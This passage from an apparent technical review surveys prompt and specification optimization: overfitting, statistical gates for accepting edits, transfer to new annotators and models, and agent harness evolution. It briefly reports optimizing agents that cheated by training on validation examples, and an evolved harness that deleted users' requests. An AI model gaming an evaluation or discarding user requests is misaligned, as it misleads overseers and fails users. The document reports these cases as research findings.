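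This test works because the agents had cheated by training a model on 5,000 validation examples, and a 128-token summary can't give a fresh agent the thousands of details that model absorbed. A team could apply the same test to a long optimized specification, such as the research agent's prompt that was nearly half training questions and answers. If a short summary of the prompt loses most of the gain, the prompt probably depends on copied details.

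The test is much less useful for a specification that is already short. Suppose an optimizer returns the luckiest of 64 one-line specifications. A fresh judge model given that line will make the same choices on the selection set and get the same inflated score. One line is long enough to preserve the inflated score because identifying one of 64 specifications takes only six bits.

The formal guarantee for these summaries is weak too. Under the uniform count, a 32-token summary has a margin of 19 points on the smallest validation sets (5,000 examples). The guarantee also covers only the fresh agent's model, not the original one. Bertran and colleagues suggest tightening it with a language-model prior, but say that nobody yet knows how to build a good one for such terse summaries.

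### Why 16 examples still mislead

Hu and Tang measured a larger inflation of 13 to 20 points, but the main difference is that they used only 16 examples. The table compares the inflation each study measured with the amount the best-of-M calculation predicts from luck, assuming every candidate has 65% true agreement and independent errors. For Hu and Tang, the calculation treats the 20 rounds of four rewrites as a single choice among 80.

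| Study | Examples | Candidates | Predicted luck | Measured inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang | 16 | 80 | 29 points | 13 to 20 points |
| Li and Long | 64 | 64 | 14 points | 2 to 3 points |
| Hu and Tang | 256 | 80 | 7 points | 1 to 5 points |
| Bertran and colleagues, one-bit feedback | 5,000 or more | Up to 50 | At most 1.5 points | At most 1.9 points |

The prediction is usually too high because real candidates are neither independent nor equally good. The last measured figure can exceed the prediction because the held-out score also has random error. Still, the number of examples matters far more than the number of candidates.

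The public benchmarks are at the safe end of this range. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, and the standard ImageNet evaluation set has 50,000. With 50,000 examples, the top score among 1,000 equally good models would exceed their true accuracy by about 0.7 points through luck, and years of research have improved accuracy by much more than that. A preference dataset of 100 pairs is at the other end, and its candidates often differ by only a few points. The record of benchmark reuse is therefore reassuring for teams with thousands of pairs, but it provides almost no evidence about teams with 100.

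A one-line specification is too short to list the answers to its training examples, which prevents one kind of overfitting. But a search can still choose one short specification over another because it scored better by chance. Suppose "Prefer the shorter answer" matches people on 12 of 16 pairs and "Prefer the clearer answer" matches on 10, and the judge model chooses differently under them on six pairs. The first specification matches people on four of those six, and the second on two. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 69% of the time.

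## Do stricter rules for accepting edits produce better specifications?

Under the greedy rule, an optimizer would replace "Prefer the clearer answer" with "Prefer the shorter answer" because the new wording won four of the six disagreements. One remedy is a *gate*, a rule that accepts a rewrite only if the evidence for it is strong. Gates block most useless rewrites, but it is much less clear whether they lead to better specifications.

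### How PACE tests a rewrite

An optimizer makes dozens of keep-or-discard decisions on the same few examples. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares it to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. PACE is a gate that treats each decision as a series of bets:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the old and new prompts on the same item. If both are right or both are wrong, discard the item.
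3. Otherwise, bet half the current wealth that the new prompt is the one that got it right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
4. Adopt the new prompt as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate α of 5%. If the items run out first, keep the old prompt.

Four wins and two losses give a wealth of 1.5⁴ × 0.5², or about 1.27. This is below the required 20, so PACE would keep "Prefer the clearer answer". Reaching 20 takes at least eight wins, or ten if there is one early loss.

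A rewrite that is no better than the old prompt passes with probability at most α. Each bet on such a rewrite is at best a fair coin toss. From a wealth of E, the average wealth after a fair bet is ½ × 1.5E + ½ × 0.5E = E, so the average can't rise above its starting value of 1, whatever the rule for when to stop. Suppose the rewrite passes with probability p. Its wealth is at least 1/α when it passes and never negative otherwise, so its average final wealth is at least p/α. Since that average is at most 1, p is at most α. Because of this result, known as Ville's inequality, the optimizer can check the wealth after every item, whereas checking an ordinary significance test that often would produce many more false positives.

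The method needs only wins and losses, so it also works with preferences. For a judge model's specification, the new version wins a pair if its choice matches the human label and the old version's does not. For a system prompt, a person can compare responses written under the old and new prompts. ZayxShawn points out that PACE accepts pairwise preferences, but tested it only on questions with right answers.

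### Experiments with a planted gain

In these tests, small Qwen2.5 models solved school mathematics problems, and another language model proposed one prompt edit per round. The acceptance rule used the same 40 items throughout a run. ZayxShawn checked each adopted edit on 120 separate items and counted the adoption as false if accuracy on them did not rise.

In the controlled experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was certain to help a great deal. Over five runs per model, the greedy rule adopted about three edits per run. Of these, 42% were false improvements with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 3-billion-parameter model. PACE adopted only the real improvement in every run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did the same, which suggests that betting was not essential here.

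The rules differed less in the accuracy of their final prompts than in the edits they accepted. With the smaller model, accuracy rose by 57 points under all three rules. With the larger one, it rose by 74 points under PACE and 54 under the greedy rule, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. When ZayxShawn planted a less harmful instruction, whose removal could raise accuracy by about 18 points, accuracy rose by the full 18 under the greedy rule and by 14 under PACE.

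A second experiment had no planted gain, and the models' answers were partly random. The greedy rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, at least 72% of which were false, while PACE averaged fewer than one. The weakest model lost an average of 4.9 points under the greedy rule, but over only three runs.

### Acceptance rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang compared the greedy rule with three stricter ones in their pre-registered study. The first is a one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level. With 16 selection examples, a rewrite needs at least five wins and no losses to pass. The second, select-then-confirm, chooses the best rewrite on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

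The third was a Bayesian threshold calibrated on earlier pilot runs. If most rewrites are harmful, a small measured gain is probably luck, so the rule estimates each rewrite's true gain from both its score and the pilot results. It adopts the best one if that estimate and the measured gain are both positive. If the errors of different rewrites are independent, this amounts to requiring a measured gain above

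threshold = average loss × (error variance / variance of true gains)

In the pilot runs for the 1.5B model on TREC, rewrites after the first round lost 9.4 points on average, and their true gains had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If a measured gain has a standard error of 8 points, which is realistic for 16 examples, the threshold for accepting a rewrite is about 12 points. With 256 examples, the standard error falls to 2 points and the threshold to less than 1 point.

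The table shows the average held-out gain over the starting sentence with 16 selection examples, in percentage points. Each figure comes from eight runs.

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar test | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

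Across all four rows, the Bayesian threshold finished 2.1 points below the greedy rule (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below, a difference that could easily be chance. With 64 examples, the greedy rule again had the highest average gain, 9.3 points compared with 7.7 to 8.6 for the others.

With 16 examples, the McNemar test was so strict that it accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs, none of which lowered held-out accuracy. The greedy rule accepted 69 rewrites, and 19 of them lowered it. The greedy rule still ended with much higher accuracy on TREC because it also accepted many rewrites that were real improvements.

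Hu and Tang did not include PACE in this study, but in earlier exploratory runs they tried a similar betting test that adjusts the size of its bets. With 16 examples, it never accepted an edit. With 64 examples, it came within 3 points of the greedy rule in two sets of three TREC runs and fell almost 10 points short in a third set of three.

### Why the two studies disagree

ZayxShawn's controlled experiment was an easy test of whether an acceptance rule keeps real improvements. An edit worth 57 points improves the results on so many of the 40 items that almost any rule will accept it. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 models made only 38% to 54% of their final gain in the first round. The rest came in smaller steps, which a strict rule often rejects.

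Preference data would probably be even harder. Suppose two specifications disagree on 20% of pairs, and the new one is truly 10 points better, so it wins three quarters of the disagreements. A set of 40 pairs would have about eight disagreements. With exactly eight, PACE adopts the better specification only if it wins them all, which happens 10% of the time. With unlimited pairs, PACE would need about 25 disagreements on average to adopt it.

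PACE has more trouble accepting specifications with smaller gains. When it bets half its wealth each time, its wealth tends to grow only if the new specification wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A specification that is 5 points better wins 62.5% of them, so PACE can accept it only after a lucky streak. Label noise has a similar effect. If 17% of labels differ from the majority choice, the specification with the 10-point gain wins only about 66% of the disagreements, and PACE needs an average of about 85 disagreements to accept it instead of 25. Smaller bets would help in both cases.

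PACE's guarantee also covers only one decision, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. If an optimizer tests 20 useless rewrites at the 5% level, it will adopt up to one of them on average. Hu and Tang note that even the single-decision guarantee fails if the optimizer picks the best of several rewrites before testing it, or reuses the same items in later rounds.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to a whole run. The method tests every candidate on fresh data and makes each test stricter than the last. The kth test has an error rate of 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth. These rates never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of adopting even one useless change during the run is at most 5%.

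One experiment tested the run-level guarantee on a program that adjusts its own settings for numerical integration. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight test problems, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the guarantee, none of the 2,000 runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every change at a constant 5% level on fresh data did equally well and took slightly fewer evaluations than the guarantee.

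In simulations with smaller gains, the run-level guarantee led to worse final results than the constant 5% level in all four settings. Nearly all the extra errors it prevented involved adopting changes that made no difference. By the tenth test, its chance of detecting a small real gain was under 5%, compared with 29% at the constant level.

Fresh data may not be enough if the optimizer influences where the data come from. This could happen if a team deploys each new specification and collects preferences on the resulting responses. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a similar gate for agents that generate their own data, but leaves it as an open conjecture whether the usual guarantees still hold in that setting.

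### Does a lucky incumbent already act as a gate?

Stricter rules help when an optimizer makes a single decision on fresh examples. When Hu and Tang replayed individual decisions this way with 16 examples, the Bayesian threshold did 0.77 points better per decision than the greedy rule. PACE avoided the greedy rule's losses mainly by accepting almost no edits. With 128 examples, the Bayesian threshold's advantage was only 0.08 points.

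Lock-in could explain why this advantage disappeared in whole runs. Suppose the incumbent's score on the reused examples is 8 points too high because of luck. A rewrite that is truly 5 points better, but doesn't share that luck, will appear 3 points worse, and the greedy rule will reject it. In effect, the greedy rule already requires such a rewrite to be more than 8 points better, and a gate would add to that threshold.

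Some evidence fits this account. With 16 examples, rewrites that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while the selection model predicts 9.7 for fresh examples. Hu and Tang also tried drawing a new selection set of 64 examples every round, which removes lock-in. The optimizer then adopted twice as many rewrites, and a larger share of them were harmful. Its final gain on TREC was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the selection set stayed the same. This comparison was exploratory, with three runs per version.

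*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* reports a similar result for its own optimizer, BudgetAPO. Drawing new examples at every step lowered the average test score on seven benchmarks by 1.4 points. Nearly all of the drop came from one benchmark, though, and rescoring the current prompt on each new sample leaves less of the budget for new candidates.

Lock-in may also block real improvements. In late rounds of Hu and Tang's runs, only 1.7% of rewrites scored better than the current version on the reused examples, while 16% scored better on held-out examples. Most of those held-out gains were too small to distinguish from zero, so the optimizer probably missed few large improvements.

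### A larger selection set or a longer search?

If the number of model calls is limited, scoring each candidate on more examples means trying fewer candidates. The selection model from earlier sections roughly estimates the best balance. Suppose an optimizer can make 256 evaluations per round, the rewrites' true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the individual error is 3 points on 100 examples.

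| Rewrites | Examples for each | True lead of the chosen rewrite over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 3.3 points |
| 8 | 32 | 3.4 points |
| 4 | 64 | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 128 | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 256 | 0 |

The balance matters little unless it is extreme. Hu and Tang tried the same five splits on TREC and found no clear differences, although the 7B model did worst with one rewrite and with sixteen.

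Experiments with existing optimizers show both sides of the trade-off between checking each edit on more examples and trying more edits. A larger selection set helped MIPROv2 on TREC but did not help GEPA, which then had far fewer candidates to choose from. In the BudgetAPO experiments, each optimizer could make only 250 calls. GEPA returned its starting prompt in 86% of runs, because on most tasks its first validation pass alone needed 300 calls. BudgetAPO used selection sets of 10 to 25 examples, which left enough calls for 11 rounds with 10 examples or four with 25. It had the highest average score with all five models tested, even though 13% of its rewrites scored more than a point below the starting prompt.

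An optimizer can also use a loose rule during the search and a strict one at the end. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) built pools of 100 prompts, admitting each rewrite if it beat its parent on three examples. They then scored only 20 prompts from each pool on the full validation set, usually 300 examples, and returned the best. Even when they picked those 20 almost entirely at random, the result beat GEPA on eight of ten combinations of model and task, though GEPA had 30 full validations. The comparison doesn't show which method is more efficient, because total resource use was not matched. It does suggest that intermediate versions don't need to pass a strict test.

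Human preference labels are usually scarcer than model calls. Scoring 16 specifications on 200 pairs takes 3,200 short judge-model calls. Most teams can afford that, so they have little reason to score candidates on only part of the selection set.

### Better specifications and truthful reports

The evidence doesn't favour any of these gates over the greedy rule for finding better specifications. In Hu and Tang's runs, using a better model to propose edits helped more than adding a gate. The greedy rule gained 26 to 33 points on TREC when a 14B model wrote the rewrites for the 1.5B model, compared with 14 to 24 when the 1.5B model wrote its own. A gate is still worthwhile if each change is expensive or time-consuming, for example because staff have to review it, or if a harmful change would be much worse than a missed improvement.

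Stricter rules also don't make the final selection score trustworthy. With 16 examples, the final score was 10 to 18 points too high under select-then-confirm and 10 to 22 points too high under the Bayesian threshold, compared with 13 to 20 under the greedy rule. These figures include the chance error in the starting sentence's score. PACE has an additional bias because it stops as soon as the results look good. If it stops after eight straight wins, for example, the new specification appears to win every disagreement.

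A gate is more useful after the search, when a team compares one finished specification with the old one on fresh pairs. PACE's guarantee then applies in full. Annotators can label the pairs on which the two specifications disagree, one at a time and in random order, and stop when the wealth reaches 20. To estimate the size of the gain, the team should instead decide in advance how many of these pairs to label.

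## Will an optimized specification hold for other people, tasks and models?

A test on fresh pairs can show that a new specification beats the old one, but only for pairs like those in the test. If the held-out set comes from the same dataset as the selection set, the two usually share the same annotators, kinds of request and judge model. A team that publishes a rubric for general use is usually claiming that it also works for other people, tasks or models. Testing each of these claims requires a different way of splitting the data.

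| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| It works for new requests | Hold out every pair from some requests, or from whole topics or sources |
| It works for new annotators | Hold out every pair from some annotators |
| It works for a new population | Hold out every annotator from some group, or recruit people from the new population |
| It works with a new judge model | Run the held-out pairs through a model that played no part in the search |

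*OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) reports results on the examples that guided the search, on held-out examples from the same dataset, and, with no further changes, on datasets from other sources. If the score dropped only on the datasets from other sources, an ordinary held-out test would not show it.

### Holding out whole annotators

A random split of the pairs puts most annotators in both the training and test sets. *PEBS* (2026) trained a model to predict preferences from 26,876 PRISM pairs by 1,391 people, using an 80/20 split "stratified by user", which usually means that each person contributes to both sets. That suits adjusting predictions to individual raters, but a good test score would not show that the model can predict the choices of people outside the training data.

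The cleanest design is to have several people label the same pairs. Suppose 20 people each label the same 50 pairs, and the optimizer uses only ten people's labels on 25 of them. The other labels form three test sets of 250 labels each: the same people on new pairs, new people on the old pairs, and new people on new pairs. If agreement is lower in both sets with new people, the specification has probably been fitted to the tastes of the original ten.

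Few datasets can be used to test a specification on new people separately from new prompts. PRISM has 1,500 annotators but only one for each prompt, so new people always bring new prompts, and a drop in agreement could come from either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. Testing a new population also requires knowing who the annotators are. PRISM records this in detail, but *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely do. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators at all, so nobody outside the project can hold any of them out for testing.

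### Do learned principles suit other groups?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which researchers learn principles or a rubric from some annotators and measure agreement with other annotators on the same requests. The closest evidence comes from Findeis and colleagues, who wrote constitutions for two PRISM groups born in different regions and tested each group's constitutions on the other group's preferences. Each constitution matched its own group's preferences well and the other group's poorly. One group's constitutions favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detail.

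This difference may reflect how the pairs were chosen rather than a difference in taste. The annotator preferred a response from the model Mistral-7b in all 30 of the first group's pairs, and rejected a response from Llama-2-7b in all 80 of the second group's. A constitution could reproduce those labels just by describing how the two models write.

Findeis and colleagues also tested how often individual principles matched people's choices, using about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. Preferring the response with a numbered list matched 62% to 73% of the choices to which it applied, depending on the dataset. But preferring the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM and only 41% in Chatbot Arena, so a rubric with that principle would help on PRISM and do harm on Chatbot Arena. PRISM concentrates on values and controversial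 topics, so differences in the requests may explain the reversal as well as differences in the people do.

The disagreement rate helps estimate how much a change of population could matter. Suppose the judge model chooses differently under the old and new specifications on 20% of pairs. If people in the original population prefer the new choice on 75% of those pairs, the new specification gains 10 points. If people in another population prefer the new choice on only 40% of them, the new specification loses 4 points. Neither the gain nor the loss can exceed the disagreement rate, so the team should measure that rate again on the new population's requests.

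### Prompts that grow longer and narrower

New requests can be harder than the old ones as well as being about other things. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, studied prompts that do well on held-out examples from the original source and badly on harder versions of the same task. They blame two changes that often occur together during optimization. The prompt gets longer, and its new rules apply to fewer inputs. For a counting task, "list each item before counting" is a broad rule, and "count tomatoes as vegetables" is a narrow one. They define

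inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

where a rule's scope is its average relevance across inputs, from 0 to 1. Their optimizer, also named TextReg, can't measure scope directly, so it never calculates this number. It uses a language model to look for signs of trouble instead:

1. **Filter.** The model sorts each suggested correction into a general rule, a patch for one case, or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. Corrections that keep recurring get more weight.
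2. **Check.** After each rewrite, TextReg checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and the model judges whether its rules have become narrower.
3. **Steer.** If either has happened, the next rewrite comes with advice to shorten or generalize. Fixing errors still takes priority.

Fu and colleagues optimized prompts on two kinds of logic puzzle with three objects, then tested them on puzzles with five and seven objects. Each run used 36 training examples over 12 steps. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, which rewrites a prompt in response to written criticism without any of these checks. The table shows results averaged over both kinds of puzzle and four runs per optimizer.

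| | Starting prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final length in tokens | 41 | 351 | 160 |
| Accuracy on held-out three-object puzzles | 87.8% | 91.0% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on seven-object puzzles | 42.0% | 39.8% | 47.0% |

A team that compared the two optimizers on held-out three-object puzzles would have chosen TextGrad, whose prompts were 7 points worse on the harder puzzles. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because a third optimizer, REVOLVE, produced prompts of only 131 tokens that scored 43.9% on seven-object puzzles.

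But the three-object and seven-object scores in the table differ in model as well as number of objects. The three-object scores come from Qwen2.5-7B, the model that ran the prompts during optimization, while the seven-object scores come from Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B. On seven-object puzzles about swapped objects, TextGrad's prompts scored 38.0% with Llama-3-8B. When Fu and colleagues also used Llama-3-8B during optimization, TextGrad scored 47.6%, and TextReg's lead fell from 10.3 points to 3.2. At least on that task, much of the reason for TextGrad's low score seems to have been the change of model.

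TextReg also makes about twice as many calls as TextGrad to the model that rewrites the prompt. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad a similar number of calls, by having it pick the best of eight rewrites at each step, TextReg's average lead across the harder puzzles fell from 7.0 points to 2.3. Discouraging narrow rules probably helps, but by less than the original 7.0-point lead suggests. The main experiments used only puzzles and arithmetic, so we don't know how much it would help with preferences.

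### Do different models apply a principle the same way?

A judge model can change even when the people and the requests stay the same, for example when a provider retires the old version. Clifford and colleagues tested how well individual principles transfer to a different judge model. They took ten original principles and ten refined ones from each of six language models and had all six models apply every principle to the test pairs.

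When two models both judged a principle applicable, they favoured the same response 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with the refined ones. One model applying an original principle twice favoured the same response both times in about 81% of cases. Different models agreed on whether an original principle applied for 83% of pairs, compared with 87% for repeated runs of one model.

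Most of the disagreement between models therefore comes from the same randomness that makes a single model disagree with itself. If every vote is equally noisy, a self-agreement of 80.5% means that a model departs from its usual vote about 11% of the time. Two models with identical usual votes would also agree 80.5% of the time. For their agreement to fall to 72%, their usual votes must differ in about 14% of cases. Averaging repeated votes would remove the randomness but not this difference in interpretation.

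Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. With the original principles, GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others only 65% to 67% of the time. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, almost as often as the average model agreed with itself. A principle may transfer fairly well between capable models but poorly to a small, cheap one.

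Findeis and colleagues saw a similar pattern with whole constitutions. GPT-4o could follow the constitutions it wrote for reversed AlpacaEval labels, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same texts. Claude models followed the best of these constitutions better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, but not as well as GPT-4o. Reversed labels are an unusually severe test because the judge has to choose the response it would normally reject.

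This is the easiest of the four claims to check because it needs no new labels. The team can rerun its held-out pairs with the new judge model under both the old and new specifications. An improvement measured with one judge may shrink or disappear with another.

### Evidence from agent harnesses

The largest tests of transfer involve agents rather than preference data. An agent's *harness* is everything around its language model, including prompts, tools, memory and the code that controls what happens next. Harness evolution improves the harness by repeatedly proposing changes, scoring them on tasks that a program or a judge model can grade, and keeping those that score well. Because a harness contains code as well as text, it can overfit in more ways than a specification can.

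In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. They used an existing method, AHE, with three models. The average success rate on the 34 unseen tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. The individual models changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points.

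They interpret this as overfitting to the evolution tasks, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a useful gain. If a quarter of the outcomes changed between the two harnesses, the standard error of the gain would be 8.6 points for a single run. Averaging two runs of each of three models could reduce it to about 3.5 points at best, so the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of 5 points.

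Several later studies do report gains on unseen tasks. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evolved a harness on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) kept a population of harnesses and merged those that solved different tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) used five benchmarks at once and had each model rewrite the harness it was running on. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) limited the size of each edit and rejected edits that mentioned specific tasks. The table gives the change from each study's starting harness, except in the fourth row.

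| Study | Evolved on | Tested on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 45 Terminal-Bench tasks | 34 other Terminal-Bench tasks | 0.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues (Harness Compass) | 50 SWE-bench tasks | 450 other SWE-bench tasks | +8.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues (DarwinX) | 94 command-line tasks | 41 others from the same benchmark | +7.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues (DarwinX) | Terminal-Bench tasks | SWE-bench Verified | +3.4 over a different harness |
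| Zhang and colleagues (DarwinX) | 300 synthetic web tasks | 1,260 real tasks in the same ten applications | +49.5 |
| Xu, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 300 tasks from five benchmarks | Other tasks from those five | +5.0 |
| Xu, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The same 300 tasks | Five other benchmarks | +12.5 |
| Xia and colleagues | Terminal-Bench tasks | SWE-bench Verified | +1.8 |

HarnessBank, another such system, improved held-out scores on all seven of its benchmarks, according to *Raven* (2026).

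The held-out tests in these studies differ greatly in how closely they resemble the data used for optimization. Harness Compass learned from 50 tasks and was tested on the other 450 from a random split, so both sets come from the same few code repositories. DarwinX's web experiment used new tasks and scored them with fixed checks instead of a judge model, but kept the same applications. Only Xu and the two transfers to SWE-bench tested on benchmarks that the search had never used.

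### Why some harnesses transferred

The biggest gains came from fixing faults that affect many kinds of task. Xu's starting harness was 49 lines long and passed every command's output to the model in full, so one very long output could end a task with an error. The evolved harness truncated long outputs, which raised the score on one of the five new benchmarks from 34 to 90. That increase accounts for most of the 12.5-point average gain across all five. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

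DarwinX's 49.5-point gain also started from a weak baseline, an agent originally built for coding. On the same web tasks, the evolved harness scored 93.0%, about 7 points higher than the 86.1% scored by an existing browser agent using the same language model.

A weak starting harness can't fully explain why the results differ, because Wang and colleagues also started with a minimal one. They suggest that a simple harness is already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that models can solve, yet Xu's harness gained 18 points with GPT-5.6 Sol on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. The two studies used different models, evolution methods and test tasks, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

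Rules against task-specific edits probably help. Harness Compass rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair. It gained 12 points on the evolution tasks and 8.8 on 450 unseen tasks, while AHE, the method Wang and colleagues used, gained 9 and 3.1. With this rule but without its other features, Harness Compass gained 6.8 points on the unseen tasks. Adding the agent's own reports of problems with its harness then raised the evolution score from 62% to 66% but lowered the unseen-task score from 58.4% to 55.8%. Finally, adding a feature that merges separately developed edits raised the unseen-task score to 60.4%.

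Xia and colleagues, much like Fu and colleagues, found that held-out tasks from the original source can fail to reveal the problem. Their method and four earlier ones performed about equally well on those tasks, but on other benchmarks the earlier methods kept little of their gain, and several performed worse than the starting harness.

Some of the reported gains are also too small to trust alone. DarwinX's 7.3 points on command-line tasks amount to three more solved tasks out of 41. Even if the evolved harness still solved every task the old one did, chance alone would produce a three-to-zero split in one direction or the other a quarter of the time. A second model also gained three tasks, which makes the result more convincing but not conclusive.

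The gain also depends on the model. The harness that Harness Compass evolved with GPT-5.4 raised that model's score on the 450 unseen tasks by 8.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.4. Claude started from a much higher score, so it had less to gain. In Xu's experiments, two models improved their harnesses by about 5 points, a third gained 2 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna made its own 9 points worse. To save space, Luna's harness deleted older parts of the conversation, including users' requests, and later edits made it delete even more. Xu's loop didn't check whether a new version scored better, and accepted any that ran.

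These results suggest that large gains from optimizing a specification carry over when the original text has an obvious fault, such as failing to say what the judge should compare. A competent specification has few such faults. The remaining gains depend more on particular tastes and topics, so there is less reason to expect them to transfer.

Average scores can also hide damage to one kind of task. When Xu continued the evolution on a new benchmark, the optimizer reran 20 old tasks in each round to protect earlier gains. One new rule made a category of old tasks impossible, and the score on the benchmark containing them fell from 47 to 38. None of the 20 old tasks rerun in that round belonged to the category. A rubric could fail in the same way on kinds of requests missing from the held-out set, such as medical questions or requests in another language. Before publishing a new rubric, a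 team can collect unlabelled pairs for each kind of request it expects, measure how often the rubric changes the judge's choices, and then label more pairs where the choices change most.

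## Which lessons of the replication crisis apply to specification search?

A held-out test protects a team only if the team runs the test it planned and reports the result, whatever it is. Psychologists learned how much can go wrong at that stage in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 published studies. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large on average. Similar failures in other fields led people to speak of a replication crisis.

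Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, had already shown how easily such results arise. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard the instrumental (p = 0.04). The researchers got this absurd result by making choices that psychologists routinely made and seldom disclosed.

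They also simulated experiments with no real effect and 20 people per group. The simulated researcher could pick whichever of two outcome measures (or their average) worked best, add ten people per group if the first test failed, decide afterwards whether to adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions. Each of these freedoms alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

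A researcher can raise the false-positive rate without trying several analyses. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. Suppose a team sees that its new rubric does badly on medical questions, decides that the rubric was never meant to cover them, and reports agreement on the rest. The team has done only one analysis, and its reason may be sincere. But if the rubric had done badly on legal questions, the team might have excluded those instead, so its test has a higher false-positive rate than the stated 5%.

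### Flexible choices in a specification search

An optimizer's own choices are only part of the flexibility. The people who run it make others:

| Choice | How it can raise the reported gain |
|---|---|
| Starting specification | A weak one leaves more room for improvement |
| Metric | The team can switch to whichever measure of agreement improved most |
| Judge model | The new wording may suit one judge better than another |
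| Data split | The team can redraw it after a disappointing score |
| Stopping time | The team can stop when the score peaks |
| Number of runs | Each extra run is another chance to be lucky |
| Run reported | The team can present its best run as typical |

Some of these choices affect results more than the improvement a team hopes to measure. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested agents that write notes after each web-browsing task and consult them in later tasks. One note-taking method, ReasoningBank, originally raised success from 46.7% to 53.9% on the WebArena benchmark. With a newer model that succeeded on 54.8% of tasks without notes, the gain was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero with three runs.

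Even that gain depended on task order. The benchmark's default order starts with easy tasks, and few researchers had thought of it as a choice. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agents with notes scored 4.5 points lower than agents without them. A prompt optimizer also processes its examples in some order, so a team should vary that order between runs.

Extra runs raise the chance of a false positive. Suppose a team runs an optimizer five times, each run returns a useless specification, and the team tests each one at the 5% level. A reader who hears only about a run that passed will assume the chance of a false positive was 5%. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one specification passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If all five tests use the same held-out pairs and their errors have a correlation of one half, the chance is about 17%.

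### What share of accepted edits help?

Even without this flexibility, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) showed that a significant result can be more likely false than true if few of the tested ideas were right.

Suppose an optimizer proposes 1,000 edits, of which 100 help and 900 make no difference. A team tests each one on fresh pairs at a one-sided 5% level, with 30% power. It accepts 30 of the 100 helpful edits and 45 of the 900 useless ones. Only 30 of the 75 accepted edits, or 40%, really help. In general, if a share π of the edits help and the test level is α,

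share of accepted edits that help = power × π / (power × π + α × (1 − π))

These inputs are realistic. In Hu and Tang's runs, between 4% and 39% of the rewrites after the first round were improvements. This test has 30% power when the true gain is 5 points, the disagreement rate is 20% and the team has 100 pairs. The greedy rule would do much worse on the same pairs. It would accept most of the helpful edits but also more than 400 useless ones, so only about one accepted edit in six would help.

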